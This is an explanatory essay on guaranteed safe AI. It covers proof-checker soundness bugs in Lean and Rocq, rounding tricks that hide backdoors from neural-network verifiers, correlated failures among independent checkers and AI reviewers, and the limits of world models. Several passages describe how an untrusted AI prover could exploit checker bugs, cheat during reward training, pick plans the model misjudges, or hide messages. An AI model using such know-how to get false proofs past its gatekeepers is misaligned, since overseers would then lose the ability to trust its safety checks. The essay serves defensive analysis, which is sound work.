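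Winterer, Zhang and Su tested Z3 and another solver, CVC4, for *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020). They swapped operators in existing formulas, such as "less than" for "at least", and looked for crashes and conflicting answers from the solvers. In a year they reported 1,092 bugs. The developers confirmed 819, including 184 soundness bugs, and fixed 685. Checkers built by AI agents have since exposed more solver defects.

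For a safety proof, the dangerous error is a false report of a contradiction. In the town, such an error could hide a combination of demand and sunshine that overloads the line. Hinted certificates would expose these errors, but producing and checking the certificates would take extra work.

Neural-network verifiers have an additional problem with rounding. A typical verifier tries to prove that a network will give the same label to every image within a certain distance of a given one. Many treat the network's calculations as exact, whereas computers round the results. For example, the common 32-bit format for decimal numbers can't represent 16,777,217. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, so the order of operations matters:

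(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In exact arithmetic, both answers are 1. Someone could design a network that performs the first calculation and behaves safely only if the answer is 1. A proof based on exact arithmetic would show that the network is safe, but the running network would get 0 and misbehave.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding to hide a backdoor from a verifier that was supposed to give exact answers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard showed that a verifier can fail even if nobody tampers with the network. They searched for inputs that made an ordinary trained network violate a property the verifier had supposedly proved.

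One response is to track rounding errors so that the verifier's bounds always contain the exact answer. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this isn't enough, because the deployed network doesn't compute the exact answer. Its result depends on the precision of the hardware and the order of operations, which can vary even between runs on the same machine. They built networks that detect such details and change their behaviour accordingly, and these networks fooled every verifier they tested.

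A verifier could in principle soundly over-approximate the arithmetic by allowing for every possible order of operations and precision. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argue that this would take far more computation. It would probably also produce looser bounds, so the gatekeeper would refuse more safe actions. A network is unlikely to contain a rounding trap by accident, but an untrusted AI that designs the network could add one deliberately, so the verifier has to allow for that.

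### Do quick fixes settle the matter?

Defenders of proof assistants can point out that researchers found these faults in the open and that developers often fixed them within days. Lean's team pushed a fix for the kernel bug behind the false Collatz disproof one hour after the report, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72711* (2026), a database entry on Hulin's bug, rates the severity as medium and lists no known attacks, although code that exploits the bug is public.

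Lean's developers still trust their system after that summer. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and about 17 million lines long. The organisation that develops Lean checked the proof and said a day later that it had "full confidence" in it, the Hindustan Times reported in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

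Critics are more worried about how quickly AI can find such faults. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* raised this concern in January 2026, before most of the year's Lean bugs came to light. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) quotes de Moura predicting that this will "keep happening" because AI is very good at exploiting such bugs. According to Lean's September notes, all three of Selsam's faults require a deliberately constructed input. That is reassuring for mathematicians checking their own work, but an untrusted prover might construct such an input.

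The defenders' figures also measure only the time between a report and a fix. The Rocq fault that Stérin helped find existed for more than a year before anyone reported it, and a fault that an AI found and kept secret would never appear in the statistics. Developers also leave some known faults unfixed. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* describes a fault in the command that lists a proof's assumptions. The fault can hide an unsafe step, and Rocq's developers list it among their unfixed bugs, though a separate checker rejects the resulting file. Another guard-checker fault, described in VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport*, affects versions up to 9.2.0. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026) still listed no fixed version on 21 November 2026.

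Repairing a checker also doesn't catch the invalid proofs it may already have accepted. Brossard points out that the highest level of Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying secure products, requires mathematical proof. If a manufacturer had used Lean for this, someone would have to check the proofs again with the repaired kernel. Rechecking stored proofs is manageable, but a gatekeeper can't undo an action that has already taken effect.

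Still, the critics' best evidence partly supports the defenders' case. Hulin, Selsam and Trail of Bits used AI to find faults and then reported them, and each repair makes the next fault harder to find. A small kernel that rarely changes could become very reliable this way. It is much less clear that repairs will keep up with new faults in a larger kernel that keeps gaining features.

In 2026 two specialists in formal verification bet $256 on whether, within a year, someone would publish an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passed Comparator but was flawed. At least two experienced Lean programmers would have to discuss the proof, and the flaw would have to go undiscovered for at least 48 hours. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a theorem that means something subtly different from what people think.

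The specialist who bet that this would happen also works in computer security and argues mainly from incentives. AI companies have good reason to train models on Lean proofs because Lean can grade them automatically, but models trained by reward often learn to cheat. It isn't clear whether OpenAI's models found bugs in Lean because researchers had asked them to or because they were cheating during training. Systems can also be vulnerable in ways their designers never considered. The Rowhammer attack, for example, corrupts memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells. The specialist therefore doubts that reviewers will catch every trick.

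The other specialist, who writes and reviews Lean code, also expects more bugs and cheating but thinks people would notice within two days. Cheating in Lean usually requires unusual commands that a reviewer can search for. A proof that passes Comparator also leaves a plain data file, which reviewers can examine with their own tools without running the AI's code. For example, one of July's exploits produces an error if someone writes out its central definition as ordinary Lean code. This specialist is more worried about a small exploit hidden in a hundred million lines of proof, and says they have thought less about misleading theorem statements.

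The second specialist may well be right about mathematics, where a proof of a famous conjecture attracts experts who want to find a mistake. A gatekeeper's proofs wouldn't get this attention. In the town, a new battery plan arrives every half hour, so a flaw that took experts 48 hours to find could affect 96 plans in that time.

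## Do several independent checkers remove the problem?

A gatekeeper can't wait days for experts to notice a flaw in its checker, but it could run several checkers and act only on proofs that all of them accept. De Moura argued for this in *Who Watches the Provers?* in March 2026, on the grounds that a false proof would have to get past every checker at once. Any one checker may contain a mistake, but a checker that somebody else wrote from scratch is less likely to contain the same one.

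Lean suits this approach because other programs can check the proofs it exports. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that compares such programs, listed 36 checkers on 28 November 2026, written in languages including Rust, C++, Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. The Arena runs them on 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid proofs, and 30 unusual cases that a checker may either accept or reject. Twenty-seven of the 36 accepted none of the invalid proofs, though some of those declined to answer many of the tests.

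Running a second checker also takes little processor time. Lean's official kernel needs about 34 minutes to check the main mathematical library, and the fastest checker in the Arena needs about one minute.

However, the 36 checkers are not all independent designs. The official kernel appears twice, as a stable release and as a nightly build. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that Lean4Lean is "not really an independent implementation" because it is based on the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes Sonanoda, which the Arena has also tested, as a modified copy of another checker, nanoda.

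### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with the help of AI. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main outside checker, which Chris Bailey had written independently in Rust.

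De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* traces this to two unrelated bugs. For certain complicated data types, Lean's kernel generates a simpler version of the type and checks that instead. If the definition never used one of its parameters, the simpler version left it out, and the kernel never checked what someone had put there. Nanoda did check it, but when an expression extracted one field from a larger structure, nanoda didn't confirm that the expression named the right type of structure. The false proof put an expression with this error in the place that Lean's kernel skipped.

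Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda fault, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it to Lean's developers, who released a corrected version the same day.

De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed two different bugs, but that users need current versions of both programs. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would indeed have rejected the disproof from the start. But the argument for using different checkers depends on their bugs coinciding only by chance, and that may not be what happened here. Kumar believes that the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suspects that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become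 available. If an AI can look up a known bug in one checker and match it to a new bug in another, anyone who is slow to install updates is vulnerable to false proofs.

Most pairs of faults don't combine this easily. When a proof exploits a fault in one checker, the other usually inspects the invalid step and rejects it. Lean's bug was unusually useful to an attacker because it left a gap that the kernel never inspected. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) confirms that an attacker could combine the gap with unrelated bugs in an external checker.

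A month later, Lean's developers fixed more faults, and Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) records how nanoda coped with them. Together with the Collatz case, this gives a small record of how much a second checker helped:

| Fault in Lean | What happened with nanoda |
|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter (the Collatz case) | An old version accepted the proof because of a different bug, which the current version had fixed |
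| Equality test that depended on earlier tests | Nanoda rejected both exploits |
| Safety check skipped for an expression the kernel couldn't classify | Nanoda accepted the false proof too |
| Overflow in the runtime's reference counter | Nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime, so the fault didn't affect it |

An up-to-date nanoda would have caught three of the four, which is well worth a few minutes of computing. The third row is worrying because the same false proof got past nanoda, even though a different person had written that checker in a different language. Lean's developers believe that Lean4Lean, the checker that is "not really" independent, did not have this bug.

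### Why the probabilities don't multiply

Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one invalid proof in 1,000. If their failures are independent, the probability that both accept the same invalid proof is:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's failures are shared, so that whenever one checker fails for such a reason, the other does too. Write p for the failure rate of each checker and β for the shared fraction. Then:

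P(both accept) = βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081

This is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if the checkers failed independently. Nearly all of the risk comes from the first term, the shared failures. Adding a third checker, or a tenth, would shrink the second term but not change the first if all the checkers share the same faults. Halving the shared fraction would halve the risk. Once there are two or three checkers, it is more useful to make them different than to add more.

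The tenth is an invented figure, and the real one is hard to measure. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must be extremely reliable. It takes about three million random tests without a joint failure to be 95 percent confident that the joint failure rate is below one in a million. By the same reasoning, a checker with a perfect score on the Arena's 97 invalid proofs could still have a failure rate of 3 percent. Even that estimate assumes the tests are a random sample, but people wrote many of them to exercise particular features of Lean.

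The figure of 1 in 10,000 is also too optimistic when an adversary chooses the proof, because it applies to random invalid proofs. An untrusted prover can make many attempts, and if the checkers are public, it can test them in private and submit only one that passes. At 1 in 10,000, ten thousand random attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. If the checkers were fully independent, the same chance would take a million attempts, which isn't many for an automated prover.

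Instead of guessing, a capable prover could read the checkers' source code and bug lists, as the AI behind the Collatz disproof may have done. The average failure rate then matters much less than whether any invalid proof would pass every checker, and how much work it takes to find one. A second checker adds to that work, perhaps a great deal, but there is no reason to think it makes the work a thousand times greater. Once the prover has found such a proof, it can reuse the trick until somebody repairs one of the checkers.

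### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers hoped to make software reliable by using independently written versions long before anyone applied the idea to proofs. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986), tests the assumption that the versions fail independently.

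Knight and Leveson gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a Pascal program that took simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students could use any reference book but could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a trusted program.

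Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, about 127 joint failures would have been expected, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after a computer has rounded the numbers. Others, testing whether three points lie on a straight line, checked for an angle of zero at one of the points and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson suspect that some parts of a problem are harder, and that people working alone make mistakes in the same places.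 They don't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct. Separating the two universities didn't prevent shared faults, and several faults in the most experienced real-time programmer's program also appeared in others.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. They had actually concluded that N-version programming may well improve reliability, but by less than the theory predicts.

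*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment forty years later with AI systems in place of students. It used the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. If these programs failed independently, they would be expected to produce 115 joint failures in a million inputs, but they produced 429.

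Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. The specification required them to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would therefore wrongly report that the points don't fit in a circle of radius 6.

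Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. Voting removed nearly all the errors that only one program made, but not the error that several programs shared. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst trio on only 419, but the trios that failed at all did so on about 416 inputs on average.

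A gatekeeper can be stricter than a majority vote. Knight and Leveson mention that Swedish State Railways ran two separately written programs for signalling around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red whenever the programs disagreed. The town with the battery could similarly use the fixed backup rule unless every checker accepts the plan. This can't make false acceptances more common, but it makes the gatekeeper refuse more good plans. Lean4Lean, for example, wrongly rejects seven of the Arena's 150 valid proofs. A unanimous vote also doesn't protect against an error that all the checkers share.

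### AI models that check one another

Some parts of a guaranteed safe system, such as the wording of a specification, have no formal checker. Having a second AI model review the first one's work on these parts helps only if the second model tends to detect errors that the first one missed.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. It compared 71 models in pairs on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

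Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this pattern holds, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes will get past a second model. In one extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, so a relying party could have picked them as independent reviewers and in effect had only one.

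The study also tested models as judges of other models' answers. The judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake.

Two models can pick the same wrong option more often than random choice would predict simply because some wrong options are more plausible than others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that accounts for how often each model picks each wrong option. It finds signs that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models share errors, but with only 46 questions the evidence is weak. Both companies' models were confident in the errors they shared, so asking a reviewer how sure it is wouldn't have helped much. For someone who depends on the review, the reason for a shared mistake makes no difference, because a plausible wrong answer that both models accept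 still gets through.

More reviewers don't necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of its questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote provided no way to identify which one.

The results for code are a little better. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have given. When the same model wrote all the programs, the share fell below 30 percent. So ten proof checkers written by one AI model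 should count for much less than ten independent ones.

### What makes checkers different

Checkers written in different programming languages can still make the same mistakes. Ron and colleagues tested AI-written programs and found 146 pairs in different languages where both programs failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The Lean Kernel Arena includes an invalid proof that six checkers in five languages wrongly accept. Nogueira and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of language.

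Writing a checker in a new language does help protect it from faults in the software underneath. The reference-counter fault, for example, didn't affect nanoda. According to Lean's August notes, kernels that don't use the arithmetic library GMP will also catch the errors that old versions of GMP can cause. Two checkers in different languages would share those errors if both called GMP.

Having separate authors helps, as nanoda's record shows, but they can still make the same mistakes, as the students did in 1986. People who learn from the same textbook, or from the official kernel's source code, can pick up the same misunderstanding. A checker that uses a different logic would probably differ more. HOL Light's kernel, for example, has no rules for data types, so it can't have bugs in them. But theorems then have to be translated from one logic to the other. Somebody has to make sure that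 each translated theorem still means the same thing, and the translator becomes part of the trusted base.

Checkers can also depend on the same funder. After the Collatz case, the organisation that develops Lean promised to invest in more independent kernels and more testing. The investment is welcome because volunteers may lose interest in maintaining a checker without pay, and the disproof got through because nanoda was out of date. But if the organisation behind the official kernel also pays for its rivals, one funder decides which of them stay up to date.

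The Arena lets anyone download most of its tests, so a fault found in one checker quickly becomes a test for all the others. This improves every checker, but in the same places, and developers learn little about undiscovered faults when the checkers agree on those tests. They could learn more from tests that they had kept secret from each other.

The checkers also share their input. In a January discussion (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026), Breitner explained that the Arena gives every kernel a proof in the same export format, and the kernel has to decide only whether that file is good or bad. If the exporter wrote a different theorem from the one the user intended, all 36 checkers could correctly accept it.

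Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers create diversity deliberately, by working out how several components could fail together and then changing the designs to prevent it. For proof checkers, that would mean starting from the list of past soundness bugs and choosing a second checker that shares no code, library or rule with the first at the points where those bugs occurred.

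## How can anyone know that a world model is right?

Even the best pair of checkers can't verify the town's 110-megawatt ceiling on demand, because the proof assumes it.

Putting years of meter readings into the certificate would not close the gap. The checker could then confirm that no recorded figure was above 110. But the proof would still have to assume that the meters work and that next year's demand will resemble last year's, and only evidence can support those assumptions.

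### Correct proofs about incomplete models

Wi-Fi encryption shows how a correct proof can give false comfort. Under a standard called WPA2, a device and an access point agree on a fresh key through a four-message exchange called the handshake. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a post on a cryptography blog, recounts that researchers proved in 2005 that the handshake produces a strong, secret key even if an attacker tampers with and replays messages. Other proofs showed that the encryption is secure as long as it never uses the same nonce, a number meant for a single use, twice with one key. WPA2 takes the nonce from a counter of the packets sent.

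*Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed how to break WPA2 anyway. The device installs the key when the third message arrives, which resets the packet counter to its starting value. Radio messages often get lost, so the access point resends the third message if it receives no reply. An attacker can provoke these repeats and pass them on, and the device then reinstalls the same key and reuses old nonces.

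This is dangerous because WPA2 encrypts a packet by combining it with a stream of bits computed from the key and the nonce. Write K for the stream, A and B for two packets, and ⊕ for the operation that compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. If both packets use the same K, then:

(A ⊕ K) ⊕ (B ⊕ K) = A ⊕ B

The stream cancels out, so an attacker who knows what A contained can read B without ever learning the key.

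The proofs were correct. The handshake proof established that the key stays secret, and *Key Reinstallation Attacks* explains that it does stay secret throughout the attack. The encryption proofs assumed that nonces never repeat. But nobody had proved that the handshake and the encryption were secure when used together, and the 2005 model didn't specify when a device should install the key. Vanhoef noticed the problem while rereading OpenBSD's Wi-Fi code.

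Later models closed this gap and exposed others. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, worked from a standard of more than three thousand pages to build the first model detailed enough to detect the attack, and gave the first formal argument that the repaired protocol is secure. *Small Leaks Sink Great Ships* (2026) describes changing an existing WPA2 model to let the attacker guess weak passwords, which revealed another attack that the original model had not shown. For WPA3, the successor to WPA2, *What a Mesh* (2026) reports that two complementary models revealed unrecognised weaknesses, and the standard now includes the fixes. Formal models therefore find real faults, but only those involving something the modellers thought to include.

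Processors have caused similar trouble for verified software. The developers of the operating-system core seL4 proved that programs can't pass on secrets by storing them in any machine state the kernel touches. But a processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, which programs may share. By timing its own reads, a program can tell which of its data another program has pushed out of the cache, and many such timings may be enough to reconstruct a secret. *Time Protection* (2018) notes that the proof doesn't exclude channels through state the kernel is unaware of. The seL4 documentation acknowledges that its hardware model misses some channels, including timing.

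Researchers are now trying to extend the proofs to timing. According to Sison (2026), this work relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software, in effect a list of how the processor must behave. Someone then has to check whether real processors behave that way. In a mailing-list exchange with Gernot (2021), the seL4 developer Gerwin Klein suggested vulnerability research, in which people attack real chips to find where the formal model is wrong. Such research uncovered Spectre and Meltdown, two serious processor flaws.

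A disclosed omission like seL4's is much less dangerous than one nobody has noticed, because users can take precautions against it. People had to study the real code and chips to find the unnoticed omissions.

### What an auditor could inspect

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it were built, regardless of how difficult that would be. Several levels of the ranking use causal models, which specify what affects what and how strongly.

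| Level | World model | What an auditor could inspect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions are implicit in the training data | The training data and the AI's behaviour in tests |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | How well its predictions match what happened |
| 2 | A learned system that generates many causal models and gives them probabilities | Samples of those models, and the weight the system gives to models that scientists already use |
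| 3 | One or more causal models that experts have audited in full | Every variable, link and number, and the evidence for each |
| 4 | A model with a proof that it soundly abstracts the laws of physics | The proof, the laws, and the measurements of starting conditions |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | The specification |

Suppose the town used a Level 1 simulator trained on five years of grid data. An auditor could confirm that it predicts ordinary days well, but would learn little about how well it predicts the day the data centre opens. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that learned models tend to make confident but wrong predictions in new situations. At Level 2, the auditor could also check that the system gives substantial weight to the engineers' own equation for the line. This is a better test, but it works only where experts already have a good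 model.

The town's equation and its two assumptions would reach Level 3 once grid experts had audited them. Level 3 is probably the most an outsider can hope for in most practical settings. Its main weakness is the boundary of the model, because an audit that covers every line of the model can still miss what lies outside it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, write that whole systems often fail because the boundary was drawn too narrowly, so that engineers study the mechanism and overlook its wider surroundings. Their examples of system failures include the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers made assumptions about how pilots would react.

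Level 4 seems to avoid only part of this problem. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current physics is completely accurate within certain domains, so a proof could start from physical laws and require the system to stay inside those domains. They acknowledge that this would take an immense amount of computation, and that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. In the town, physics can be used to predict when a power line will overheat but not how many people will move there.

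Level 5 avoids the problem by making a much weaker claim. The claim that the AI never requests more than 25 megawatts from the battery concerns only the AI's output, so it can hold in every possible world, unlike the claim that the line never overloads. A system can mix levels, with strict models of its equipment and looser ones of people, but a guarantee about the line is no better than the worst model it depends on.

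### The price of a safe model

Dalrymple and colleagues define a world model as sound if, for every move the real system can make from one state to another, the model has a matching move between its descriptions of those states. A sound model can also include moves that the real system can't make.

Allowing for the extra moves drains the battery faster, though. After the data centre opens, the town's engineers need a higher ceiling on demand. To keep the line within 100 megawatts when the sun isn't shining, the battery has to release at least the ceiling minus 100. Raising the ceiling from 110 megawatts to 120 therefore raises the minimum release from 10 megawatts to 20, which would empty a battery holding 100 megawatt-hours in five hours, even if demand never came near the ceiling.

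Now suppose the engineers choose 130 to be on the safe side, and the battery can release at most 25 megawatts. The model is still sound, but it is useless because the worst-case load is then 130 − 0 − 25 = 105 and the gatekeeper refuses every plan. The backup rule, which releases only 20 megawatts, has no valid proof either.

More detail can make it useful again. If the panels always produce at least 8 megawatts around noon, the worst case at that time is 130 − 8 − 25 = 97 megawatts, and a plan can pass. But "at least 8 megawatts" is a new claim about the world, and somebody has to find evidence for it.

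People's behaviour is even harder to bound than sunshine. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person in the model a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. For a self-driving car, the set could include stepping into the road at any moment. Including that behaviour would be sound, but the car could hardly drive past anyone, because any pedestrian might step in front of it.

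Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a way to avoid modelling the reader of an AI's answer. If a proof shows that the answer is the only correct one, the AI can only give it or decline, so it has at most one bit of influence over the reader. This would stop it from hiding messages in its choice of answer. Few practical problems have a single correct solution, though. For those with several, Ammann suggests limiting how much information the AI's choice can carry.

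### How errors add up

Even a small error rate ε per step wears down the (1 − ε)ⁿ guarantee over n steps. With ε at 1 in 10,000, it falls as follows:

| Steps | Time in the town | Value of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 day | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 3 weeks | 90% |
| 10,000 | 7 months | 37% |

These figures are minimums, since a model can be wrong without anything overloading. They also cover only errors in the model, so any risk that the specification permits is additional.

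The formula also depends on how errors relate to earlier steps. It holds if, whenever the model has been right so far, the probability that it is wrong at the next step is at most ε. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives (1 − ε)ⁿ. If people know only that each step, taken separately, has an error probability of at most ε, the guaranteed value is lower:

1 − nε

This happens when the errors never overlap, so each step adds its full ε to the total risk. The result is still 90 percent at 1,000 steps but zero at 10,000. Errors that cluster, for example during a heatwave, spoil fewer runs but affect many steps in each.

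A more serious difficulty is that the AI influences which situations arise. Suppose the model was right about 9,999 of the last 10,000 plans, all written by human operators. An AI that searches a huge number of plans for one with excellent predicted results may pick the kind the model gets wrong, because a plan whose results the model overestimates looks the same as a good plan. So ε has to hold for the plans the AI will choose, and the model's record on the operators' plans doesn't establish that.

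Dalrymple and colleagues give the formula for anyone who has "reason to believe" in some ε, but they don't say who could certify it. A statistician would need about 30,000 steps without an error to be 95 percent confident that ε is below 1 in 10,000. That takes about 20 months in the town, and the result applies only if the town stays the same. A grid operator with decades of records could make a reasonable case for a particular ε. There are no records for an AI that manages a new kind of factory, so ε would be an expert's opinion. Regulators have faced similar shortages of data with models of hurricanes, reactors and banks.

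### Using many models

People could require a plan to be safe in every model in a set, instead of certifying one model. They then wouldn't need to know which model is right, but they would have to trust that at least one covers what really happens. As with proof checkers, adding models helps little if they all omit the same thing. Ten models of the town written before anyone had heard of the data centre would probably all leave it out.

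A large set of models also creates a problem, because somebody can nearly always think of a model in which a given plan ends badly. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose ignoring models that the evidence has made sufficiently implausible. They compare the remaining models to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right. The others could outvote that person, but if the committee adopts the highest risk that any member predicts, it can't underestimate the true risk.

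Their method starts with a prior, which is the probability each theory has before any data comes in, and updates it by Bayes' rule. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable and chooses a small number α. A theory stays on the committee if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

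then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays on the committee forever. The highest risk that any member predicts is therefore an upper bound on the true risk.

Suppose the town considers two theories. In the first, demand follows the old pattern and a certain plan has a 1 in 20,000 chance of overloading the line. In the second, the data centre is about to open and the chance is 1 in 5. The second theory had a prior of 2 percent, but after months of ordinary demand its probability has dropped to 1 in 5,000. Averaging the two predictions gives:

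0.9998 × 0.00005 + 0.0002 × 0.2 ≈ 0.00009

This is just below the specification's limit of 1 in 10,000, so the plan would pass. If δ is 1 percent in the cautious method, α must be below 0.0002 to protect the second theory. With α set to 0.0001, the second theory stays on the committee, the bound is 1 in 5, and the gatekeeper rejects the plan.

The theorem doesn't apply if the true theory has a prior of zero. If none of the theories includes a data centre, no amount of data will add one that does. Anyone relying on the guarantee therefore has to trust the list of theories, the prior, and whoever chose α. For realistic problems they would also have to trust a neural network to estimate the probabilities, since exact calculation is usually impractical. Bengio and colleagues ask how to make sure the AI proposing the actions hasn't learned to exploit errors in those estimates.

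In their experiment, an agent played a game with ten options whose payoffs it had to learn, and a payoff above a certain threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. With α close to zero, the safeguard was so cautious that it rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Values in between did about as well as simple averaging.

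The game had 1,024 equally likely theories, so the theorem gives a guarantee only if α is below 1 in 1,024. Values that low are at the cautious end of the range, where the safeguard blocks the most. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems.

Data about harm also has to come from some recording process. The theories "harm happened" and "the instruments recorded harm" make identical predictions until the instruments fail, so past data can't distinguish them. Bengio and colleagues suggest treating tampering with the record as a harm in itself. A sufficiently small α would then keep both theories on the committee, and the AI could avoid tampering even if no tampering had happened before.

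### Monitors and short permits

The Wi-Fi flaw suggests how useful it can be to check the model with a runtime monitor. The encryption proofs explicitly assumed that nonces never repeat, and a device could have watched for repeats and stopped sending. But a monitor can check only the quantities that somebody chose to predict and measure. A monitor built around seL4's hardware model would have had no timing predictions to check.

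Monitors can also detect a problem too late. If demand jumps from 105 to 120 megawatts on a dull day, with the battery releasing 15, the line is already carrying 105 megawatts when the monitor detects the problem. In Ammann's design, the gatekeeper also checks that the backup could still restore safety. This leaves more room for error because the check covers a couple of steps ahead. The proof then has to cover only a short period. However, people have to trust the backup and the calculation of which situations it can recover from, and that calculation also uses a world model.

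Anyone relying on a world model also has to trust the sensors. Bloomfield and Rushby favour simple safeguards that watch AI systems as they run, and they call guaranteed safe AI "speculative". But they acknowledge that a safeguard for something like a self-driving car often needs AI to recognise what is around the car, so the safeguard depends on the kind of component it was supposed to control. They recommend several different layers of safeguards, ending in conventional ones that engineers can fully understand.

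Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest authorising an AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless someone verifies it again. In the town, a one-day permit has a guarantee of 99.5 percent, but 208 of them in a row multiply out to 37 percent, the same as the guarantee for seven months. Shorter permits help only if somebody uses each renewal to compare the model with new evidence and is willing to refuse. They also don't protect against an action today that causes harm next month, unless the model covers next month.

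### Can anyone build good enough models?

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that guaranteed safe AI only moves the problem, because developers now have to convince people that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't. Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit.

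Moving a problem is worthwhile if doing so makes it easier. A ceiling on a town's electricity demand is much easier to test than the inside of a neural network, so Ammann is right in that case. Whether the same holds for an AI that talks to people is much less clear, because nobody knows how to write down how a conversation can affect someone. Developers need threat modelling in either case, because it is also a way to find what a world model has left out.

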